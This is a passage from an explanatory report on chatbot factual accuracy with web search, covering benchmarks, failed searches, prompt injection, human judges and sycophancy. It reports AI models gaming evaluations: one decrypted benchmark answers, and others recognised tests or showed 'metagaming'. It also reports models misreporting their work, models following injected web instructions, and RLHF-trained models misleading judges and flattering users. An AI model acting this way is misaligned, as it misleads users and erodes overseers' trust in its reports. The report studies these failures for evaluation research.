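| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns show results on different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact effect of search. Still, the gap between the best and worst of these models is 46 points from memory and only 11 with search. Search seems to make differences in what models remember matter less, as it did for o3 and o4-mini.

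Scores on the FACTS search test are also well below the 95% on SimpleQA. A question whose answer is on one page is easy for a model that can find the page. The FACTS search questions also require the model to combine information, which adds steps where it can make mistakes.

### Why accuracy and error rate belong together

Claude Opus 4.5's 30.6% from memory could mean that it gave wrong answers to the other questions or that it declined to answer many of them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Here are invented results for two chatbots on the same 100 questions:

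| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Chatbot that sometimes abstains | 55 | 10 | 35 |

The first chatbot answers more questions correctly, 60% against 55%, but it gives four times as many false answers. When the second chatbot answers, it is right 85% of the time, against 60% for the first. The first is the better choice only if a right answer does at least six times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

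When OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access, two of its models had similar accuracy but very different error rates. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it must have abstained on about half. The older model would rank slightly higher on a leaderboard that listed only accuracy.

The same problem affects comparisons of a model with and without search. Suppose a search tool lets each of the invented chatbots answer 30 more questions correctly. The first one's wrong answers fall from 40 to 10. If the second one uses the tool only where it would otherwise have abstained, its abstentions fall from 35 to 5 and it still gives 10 wrong answers. Both gain 30 points of accuracy, which makes them more useful, but only the first becomes less likely to mislead anyone. Readers need the numbers of right answers, wrong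 answers and abstentions in both conditions to tell these outcomes apart.

### BrowseComp and facts that are hard to find

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether models can find information that a few simple searches will not turn up. It has 1,266 questions with short answers. The question writers started from a fact and described it through clues that are hard to search for but easy to confirm.

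In an invented example, the question writer picks a particular bridge and asks for the name of a bridge that opened in the 1930s, closed for a year after a flood in the 1970s, and was designed by an engineer who had once played the cello professionally. Someone who already has the name can check the three clues in a few minutes, but someone without it may have to look through hundreds of bridges, because no search engine has a list of bridges designed by former cellists.

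OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. The tool barely helped GPT-4o, which stopped searching after a few queries. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to carry out long searches, answered about half correctly, but it was also built on a stronger model, so the search training doesn't explain the whole difference.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With 1,266 questions, chance can move a score by a point or more, so the first three are effectively tied. Scores rose from about 2% to more than 90% in under 18 months, one of the clearest improvements in this field. OpenAI admitted in 2021 that WebGPT struggled with challenging questions, and the rise shows progress on that problem, at least where the difficulty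 lies in finding the answer.

BrowseComp is easier than some everyday questions in one respect, because its clues let a model check whether its answer is right and keep searching if it isn't. A question about whether a new drug is better than an old one has no such clues, so the model has to decide when it has seen enough evidence. Every BrowseComp question also has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a search has failed.

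### Leaked answers and recognised tests

When a test allows web search, a model may find a page that gives the test question with its answer, because people post benchmark questions online and discuss examples in research papers. The model would then score a point without doing any of the research.

OpenAI encrypted BrowseComp's questions and answers to make such leaks less likely, but capable models can sometimes get around this. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that on two BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answers. Two questions out of 1,266 barely affect the score, but a developer who didn't read the record of the model's work would not have known that it had decrypted the answers.

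Developers have some defences against models looking up test answers online. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on biology questions with browsing, it blocked a list of websites and removed results from them. It also used software to flag possible cheating in the browsing records, and staff reviewed every flagged case. Such checks catch a visit to an answer key more easily than a visit to a page that mentions the answer in passing.

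Leaked answers matter particularly for comparisons with and without search, because a web page containing them can raise only the score with search. SimpleQA's questions have been public for years, so its results may somewhat overstate the effect of search. HalluHard is less exposed to this problem because it has no short answer key for a model to find. Its answers are several paragraphs long, and the software checks them against the sources they cite.

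A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if it never finds the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how an answer will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that infers it is probably being graded might open five sources instead of its usual two, and its score would then overstate its accuracy in ordinary use. OpenAI measures metagaming in models' written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

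### Error rates in ChatGPT conversations

Tests on questions from real conversations avoid some of these problems because the questions have no published answers. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested models with browsing switched on, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and another language model with web access checked the responses for errors. According to the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained errors, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's.

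The newer model's responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, compared with 7.7 for o3, so its improvement did not come from saying much less. The grading was less certain, since people who assessed the claims independently agreed with the grading model only 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grading model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

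OpenAI's later reports concentrate on harder cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update of the model, describes three sets of prompts:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI attributes the gains partly to the model making better use of the sources it finds. These tests compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of search.

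OpenAI said the previous update, from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, also reduced inaccurate claims by 37.3% in conversations that users had flagged (The Verge, 2026). If the two sets of flagged conversations were similar, the two updates together removed about three-quarters of the inaccurate claims in them.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where lower is better. The benchmark seems to measure false claims a chatbot makes about its own capabilities, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" from one that can't send reminders. The page lists it among the alignment results, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores.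 The result should therefore not be read as a continuation of this series, or the 4.2% as the share of Astra's statements about the world that are false.

OpenAI tested Astra's factual accuracy separately, again on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI measured whether the model made any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was largest when the models had very little time to reason, which matters because many people use chatbots for quick answers.

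OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The way it selected these conversations can also exaggerate progress. Some wrong answers are partly bad luck, and an older model might answer correctly if asked again. If a set contains many of these unlucky failures, a newer model will do better on it even if the two models are equally accurate overall. This cannot explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because Sol also made about 60% fewer errors on the fact-heavy conversations, which OpenAI had not chosen for past failures. For Astra, the system card's section on hallucinations covers only flagged conversations, so the size of Astra's improvement in ordinary use is less certain.

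## Tests with unfamiliar, misleading and unanswerable questions

Every question in SimpleQA and BrowseComp has an answer, and models tested on them with browsing have a working search tool. People also ask chatbots about things that nobody has written down, that changed last week or that never happened. Some web pages contradict one another, and some are written to deceive. OpenAI's 2021 phrase "challenging or unfamiliar circumstances" could cover all of these situations, and chatbots have improved much more on some than on others.

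### Searches that find nothing useful

A search engine nearly always returns something, even when no page in its index answers the question. A search for the date a village windmill burned down might return a history of the village and a report of a fire at a different mill. The model gets no sign that the search has failed, and it now has plausible material for a wrong answer.

Selvendran (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Search Engines Never Say No*. The experiment used 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two passages. The models searched an index of 21 million passages, which included the passages with the answer in one condition but not in the other.

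Selvendran then replaced the tool's usual results with a single sentence refusing the request, without telling the models to expect it. On average, two open models from the Qwen3 family abstained on 23% of the unanswerable questions with the usual results and 97% with the refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28% to 57%. Nearly every additional abstention replaced a wrong answer.

None of these models had any extra training, so the Qwen3 models must already have been able to abstain, but they rarely did so when irrelevant passages made a search look successful. The refusal beat an instruction in the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation) by 51 points on average, probably because an instruction to abstain is of little use to a model that can't tell when it applies. A refusal with an explanation worked better than one with only a code,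 and a mild warning didn't help.

The refusal had little effect on some models. Search-R1 ignored it and made up search results, perhaps because its training had never rewarded it for saying "I don't know". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and the refusal raised their abstention by only 2 points, compared with 16 for an instruction in the system prompt.

These questions did have answers, and a strong model may well give them correctly from memory. But someone who watches a chatbot search and then reads its answer will assume that the answer came from the search. Unless the chatbot says otherwise, they will trust the answer more than the evidence justifies.

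### Detecting that a search has failed

The main refusals were always correct because Selvendran knew which passages were missing. A real search tool would have to detect whether its results contain the answer. Selvendran tried several detectors, from a simple predictor based on the search engine's relevance scores to a language model that judged whether the passages supported an answer. All of them performed much worse than the perfect refusals. For models that obey a refusal, the main obstacle is therefore the search tool's detector.

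A detector can also wrongly refuse questions that have an answer in the index. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer there, and that a hypothetical detector refuses 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Assume also that the model abstains whenever the detector refuses, and that without the detector it would answer three-quarters of the unanswerable questions wrongly and all the answerable ones correctly. The detector would then prevent 45 wrong answers and 45 correct ones.

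If only 20 of the 1,000 questions have no answer, the same detector prevents 9 wrong answers and loses 49 right ones. A developer therefore needs to know both how accurate the detector is and how often its users ask questions that search cannot answer. Selvendran's experiment can measure the accuracy but not how often such questions arise.

### When the search tool is broken

In a simpler test, *Broken Search Tool*, which OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. OpenAI's description does not include the wording of the tasks or explain whether the tool returns an error message or is missing altogether. One possible task would be to find tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, which the model would fail if it gave a confident forecast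 without mentioning that it couldn't search.

The test measures whether a model discloses that it couldn't search. A model that admits this passes even if it then gives a wrong answer from memory, while one that gives the right answer without mentioning the problem fails. Disclosure is still valuable because a user who knows that the chatbot couldn't search can look elsewhere.

OpenAI compared each newer model with an older one, with both set to reason for as long as they could:

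| Older model | Newer model | Older model's failure rate as a multiple of the newer one's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Nearly 3 |

OpenAI slightly revised the test after making the first comparison, so the table does not show that GPT-6 Sol is more open about failed searches than Astra. Multiples also don't show how common the problem is, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The models ran without the standard instructions that OpenAI adds in its products to discourage this kind of deception, so ChatGPT should fail less often.

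The improvement probably comes from training and not just from greater capability. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model than Astra, and OpenAI trained it on the same types of data in the same way. But OpenAI describes changes at every stage, from the pretraining text to the grading in reinforcement learning, and does not test them separately, so the result can't show how much human feedback contributed.

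A related test measures how often a model's final report on a coding task contains misleading statements, such as a false claim to have checked its work. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks that tend to elicit dishonesty, so these rates too are higher than in normal use.

In September 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet safety standards. GPT-6.2 followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An unavailable search tool is one such obstacle, so GPT-6.2 may have lost some of the earlier improvement, although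 the finding includes no separate result for broken searches.

Disclosing a failure is also not enough if the model explains it wrongly. In *An Epistemic Failure*, Tow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to examine documents on his website and suggest questions that visitors might ask about them. ChatGPT said it could not reach the pages and speculated that the site was blocking automated visitors, though Tow could open them himself. It then gave him advice, with footnotes, about documents it had not opened.

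This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a reply like this might well pass OpenAI's test, because it reports that something went wrong. A stricter test would also check whether the model gives the right cause and whether it then describes pages it has not read.

### Conflicting pages

*SealQA* (2025) is a benchmark of factual questions for which web searches may return conflicting, irrelevant or unhelpful pages. Its Seal-0 set contains questions that challenged the strongest models of the time. Seal-Hard is a wider set of difficult questions, and LongSeal tests whether a model can find the relevant information among many distracting documents.

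The leading models of 2025 did poorly, including those that could run their own searches. Unhelpful search results easily misled them, and more computation per answer often did not reliably improve their results. In LongSeal, the models were less prone than earlier ones to overlook material in the middle of a long input. They still had difficulty identifying which information was relevant, and this seems to have been a bigger problem than overlooking parts of the input.

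Extra reasoning may help little when web pages repeat the same error. Suppose someone asks how many steps a lighthouse has, and five websites say 199 while two say 214. If each site is independently right 70% of the time, and one of the two numbers must be correct, the probability that it is 199 is 93%. But if the five sites all copied one old brochure, they count as a single source, and if the other two counted the steps separately, the probability that 214 is correct is 70%. The model has to find out where the sites got their figures, because it can't learn this by reasoning about how many sites give each number.

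The models tested in *SealQA* are well over a year old, and the best BrowseComp scores rose from about 50% to more than 90% between April 2025 and September 2026. Current models probably do better on conflicting pages too. But the BrowseComp gains are only weak evidence of this, because a BrowseComp question contains clues that confirm the right answer once the model has found it, while nothing on the five lighthouse sites shows that they are wrong.

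### Facts that have changed

When a fact has recently changed, outdated pages that were once correct may far outnumber the current ones. Suppose 40 pages name the former head of a harbour authority and only three name her successor. A search that returned five of these pages at random would include at least one of the three new ones only 32% of the time. With ten pages, the chance rises to 56%. Even then, most of the pages the model reads will probably give the old name, so it has to give the dates more weight than the number of pages.

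Real search engines don't choose pages at random, and one that ranks recent pages higher would help considerably when facts have changed. This depends on the model detecting that the answer could have changed, because a model with high confidence in the old name may not search.

Several of the benchmarks and training methods that have driven progress leave out the problem of answers that change over time. SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers stay the same, so a model can score 95% without ever having to choose between an old page and a new one. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a fixed answer key. Such training does not teach a model to prefer the newer of two pages, and it would penalise correct answers if the key were out of date.

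### Planted falsehoods

People can publish false pages to mislead chatbots. Propaganda sites do this on a large scale, and auditors have tested public chatbots on these pages. Planted pages are harder to deal with than outdated ones because the usual remedies can backfire. Preferring recent pages helps a chatbot handle changed facts, but it can also favor a false page that is recent. Checking whether several pages agree protects against a single false page but not against several by the same author.

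In a test of Search-G1, Cheng and colleagues altered a retrieved passage and counted it as a failure if the model kept its original answer. Keeping the answer is a mistake if the change is a genuine update, but it is right if the change is a planted falsehood.

Training a model to rely more on what it retrieves, or less, therefore fixes one problem but worsens the other. The model needs a good estimate of whether the particular page is trustworthy. Human feedback can help with this if judges look into who published a page and why, but it helps less if they only compare the answer with the quoted passage, as GopherCite's judges did.

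### Questions with false assumptions

Some questions contain a false assumption. If someone asks what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, a chatbot might answer 1911, the year of her second. Or it might say it couldn't find the year, which is not false but leaves the person believing there was a third prize. The best answer is that she won only two.

Abstaining is therefore a safe but not very useful response to a question with a false assumption. Better search may not be enough to produce a correction either. Pages about Curie's two prizes contain everything the chatbot needs to correct the question, but a tool searching for the year of a third prize could classify them as irrelevant. If the tool then returned a refusal like those in Selvendran's experiment, the chatbot would not receive those pages. The tool could avoid this by returning the closest matches along with the refusal,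 as long as the model did not treat them as an answer.

Feedback can teach a chatbot to correct false assumptions in users' questions if the people judging its answers notice them. WebGPT's test with questions phrased in sceptical and believing ways was too small to show how much such assumptions affect answers. In a larger test, researchers could ask each question with and without the false assumption, and score corrections separately from abstentions.

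### Rare subjects and less-used languages

Questions about rare subjects combine several of these difficulties. Few pages cover such subjects, so there may be nothing to contradict a mistaken page, and the only page available may be outdated. Selvendran's test with missing passages reproduces one of these difficulties, a search that finds nothing useful. But its questions came from popular collections, and a strong model may have learned many of the answers in training. On an obscure subject, the model is likely to have learned as little as a search would find, so answering from memory, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did, is riskier there than it was in the experiment.

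The two collections are also in English. If someone asks a question in Faroese, the model may have to search for pages in English or Danish, which means translating the question and then the answer. If these two extra steps were as difficult as the others, they would reduce the chance of a correct answer in the earlier four-step example from 81% to 74%. Searching in a more widely used language also works much better for a question about chemistry than for one about a local bus service, which may be covered only in Faroese.

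More human feedback is hard to get on obscure subjects. For example, few people can judge answers about Faroese fishing law, because they need to read the language and know the law. Training a chatbot to decline to answer is easier to extend to such subjects, because a judge can see that the retrieved pages don't mention a subject without knowing anything about it.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

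A web page can contain text that tells the model to do something its user didn't ask for. Developers call this *prompt injection*. Browsing exposes the model to this risk because it receives the page and the user's request as text in the same input and has to determine which to follow.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to manipulate it through instructions in third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, computer use and other tasks with tools. It gave each scenario up to 15 attempts and estimated the chance that at least one would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra, tested with its safeguards on, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

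A single attempt would presumably succeed between about 0.6% and 8.5% of the time, so the 8.5% figure probably overstates the risk from visiting one malicious page. The lower figure assumes that attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, while the higher one assumes that attempts always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest.

The outside test showed a much smaller improvement, by a factor of about three. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which is also the source of its internal test. Models usually improve most against the kinds of attack they have practised on, so the outside result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although the two tests count failures differently. Most of the practice attacks came from a machine, which can produce far more of them than human testers could.

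In another test, OpenAI gave models a browsing task but no internet connection. They could reach only a simulated message board, which contained instructions to behave improperly. In samples where the models found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate with the apparent authors in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%. For GPT-6 Sol, the rates were 26% and 11%. GPT-6 Astra tried to communicate in 27% but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary browsing.

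In these tests, a model fails if it takes a harmful action, such as sending out private data. Hidden text could also affect what a chatbot tells its user, and a model that refuses to make an unauthorised payment might still repeat a slanted claim. The published rates do not measure this effect.

Resisting hidden instructions may also make a model less responsive to genuine messages from its tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the search tool's refusal but gave more weight to the system prompt. Selvendran's results do not show why, but the models may have learned in training to give little authority to anything that arrives with search results. If so, developers would need to let the tool report failures in a way that web pages could not imitate.

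### Which failures shrink as models improve

Chatbots have improved most clearly at reporting that a search tool is broken and at resisting hidden instructions. In both cases, the developer sets up the test and knows what should happen. For example, software can check whether the final message mentions that the search tool was switched off, without needing the answer to the user's question. Developers can therefore easily produce large amounts of training feedback. GPT-6.2's more frequent omission of known obstacles suggests that such gains can be lost between versions.

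Progress is harder to establish when the grader needs to know the truth. To reward a model for choosing correctly between conflicting pages, someone has to find out which page is right, and a judge who relies on the same pages may make the same mistake. *SealQA* suggests that more computing is not a dependable substitute for this checking. In Selvendran's experiment, the strongest Claude models responded no better than the small Qwen3 models to a message that the search had failed. Their greater knowledge may let them abstain less often, but it may also make them more likely to answer without evidence.

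Of the three remedies, giving models better information about whether a search has worked has the most direct experimental support. In Selvendran's test, this helped the smaller models much more than an instruction to abstain did. No experiment here isolates the effect of more human feedback as directly. OpenAI's models improved after changes to their training as a whole.

### How often such cases arise

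Researchers construct difficult cases partly because a random sample of questions would contain too few of them. A failure that affects one question in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. But it would affect 120,000 answers a week if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question. A constructed test can reveal such a failure, but it doesn't show how rare the failure is.

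Models may also recognise a constructed test. OpenAI reports that on some very difficult hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs that the model thought it was being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. A model that suspects a trick question may be more likely to abstain than it would be with a real user. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. He argues that because tests are becoming more misleading, a steady score can mean that developers are losing ground.

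A *deployment simulation* comes closer to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to a model, removed the last turn of each conversation and had newer models write a replacement. Software then checked for bad behaviour, including concealed uncertainty. It flagged less serious problems in 13.62% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concealed uncertainty was among the types that were less common with Astra. Even here, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

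These were programming tasks inside one company, so the percentages do not apply to questions that the public asks ChatGPT. Developers could use the same method on ordinary conversations in which a search returned nothing relevant, a page had changed or the sources disagreed. It would show how often each problem occurs and how often the model handles it badly, and developers need both figures to decide whether a search tool should refuse more often. How often planted pages cause problems would still be hard to estimate this way, because the people who publish such pages can change their methods when chatbots improve.

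## Studies of the people who judge answers

Human feedback can teach a chatbot to be accurate only if the people who give it can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, but two people can agree and both be wrong. Some researchers study judges by looking for patterns in large collections of votes. Others ask people to judge answers that the researchers already know are right or wrong, and count the mistakes.

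### What voters preferred in Search Arena

Search Arena is a public website where people ask two chatbots that can search the web the same question, read both answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analyse 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from March to May 2025. The users came from 136 countries and wrote in 71 languages, and 58% of the questions were in English. Users asked for a specific fact in only about a fifth of the questions. In most of the others, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions, which rarely have a single correct answer.

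To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use:

probability that a voter prefers A to B = sigmoid(strength of model A − strength of model B + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, on a normalised scale. Each c is a coefficient fitted to the votes. If two models are equally strong, a coefficient of 0.27 means that a one-unit advantage in that feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. These are the main results, which come from several separate analyses:

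| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +0.334 |
| More citations | +0.209 |
| More citations that support the claim | +0.29 |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the claim | +0.27 |
| Cites technology sites, such as Stack Overflow | +0.073 |
| Cites community sites and blogs, such as Substack | +0.061 |
| Cites social media | +0.057 |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 |

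For the two rows on support, software fetched the cited pages for about 800 conversations, and a language model classified each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Many linked to pages on a related subject or followed a claim that went slightly beyond what the page said, so a voter would have had to open the page to notice. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

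Voters may have had good reason to disfavour answers that cited Wikipedia. In one example about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. The preferences for types of source are also small and less certain than the others. When Arena, which runs the website, analysed about 7,000 of the earlier votes with all the features in one formula, only length and the number of citations remained significant.

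### Why a pattern in votes is not yet a cause

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Citations may persuade voters, or they may be more common in answers that voters like for other reasons. An answer that covers more of a topic makes more claims, so it tends to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones. The formula adjusts for the general strength of each model, but not for qualities that nobody measured. An experiment could settle the question by showing different people the same answer with some of the references removed at random.

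The website randomly showed some answers in their developer's own citation style and others in a standard one. The standard style had a coefficient of 0.044, equivalent to raising an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 51%. Because the assignment was random, this small effect is probably causal.

In another test, the researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chatbot website. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search for factual questions. Since voters couldn't see the citations, they must have been responding to the answers themselves, so votes do contain some information about quality.

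These votes are a poor guide to accuracy, however. The researchers tested ten of the search models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, and all ten answered between 89% and 93% correctly. Yet their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The search version of GPT-4o mini had the lowest win rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, but GPT-4o mini scored slightly better on SimpleQA, with 91.2% to Gemini's 90.6%. The models may differ more in accuracy on the harder questions that users ask, but a developer who trained on these votes would mostly be rewarding qualities other than accuracy.

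### Judges who know less than the answer key

Votes on open questions can't show how often judges are wrong, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge small models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, with access to the story. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. The judges earned more for correct decisions.

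The researchers trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model based on public chatbot votes and one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
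|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. In the second version of the story task, the judges did worse than chance. They were putting in no less effort, since they still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

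The trained story model was better at inventing convincing statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled judges far less.

### The dispute over the story experiment

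In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two serious problems in the code. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

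The three researchers then repeated the training with public votes, using a newer model that reasoned in writing and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they returned to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges often can't check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this, and their criticism seems right for the story task. Developers would normally try to give both models the text that the question is about. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

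The measurements of people are more reliable. The judges had the full story, yet they approved about two-thirds or more of the wrong answers the model gave after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat these measurements or retrain the programming model, where shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

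### How approval turns into sycophancy

A judge can also prefer a false answer because it agrees with what the user already thinks. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five chatbots they tested agreed with users in this way. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this.

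To see whether human feedback encouraged chatbots to agree with users, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data using 23 features, then measured which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

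Another test used 266 misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that agreed with a mistaken user and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Adding an explanation helped, but the model still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

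A small preference for agreement can have a large effect once developers train on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the effect for an ideal version of reinforcement learning. If every answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores the same amount more than every answer that corrects them, their result simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

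Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and agreeing scores one point more than disagreeing, a gap that corresponds to 73% of judges preferring agreement. After training, the model agrees 54% of the time with β at 1 and 76% with β at 0.5. A model that starts by agreeing only 1% of the time rises to just 2.7% with β at 1 and 6.9% with β at 0.5, so firm prior knowledge gives some protection.

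Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough points for agreement to stop it from increasing. In the example, the deduction would be one point. A developer would still need to know which of the users' beliefs were false, because otherwise the deduction would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who were right.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. They also found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced some forms of sycophancy.

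### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This reward is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour answers that agree with them.

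OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment that separates their effects.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as hallucination block a release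 even when users' ratings were good.

The people who gave these ratings were judging answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Hired judges usually have less at stake, so their feedback may be less biased towards agreement. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the amount of bias depends a good deal on whom developers ask and how they ask.

### Sycophancy measured in 2026

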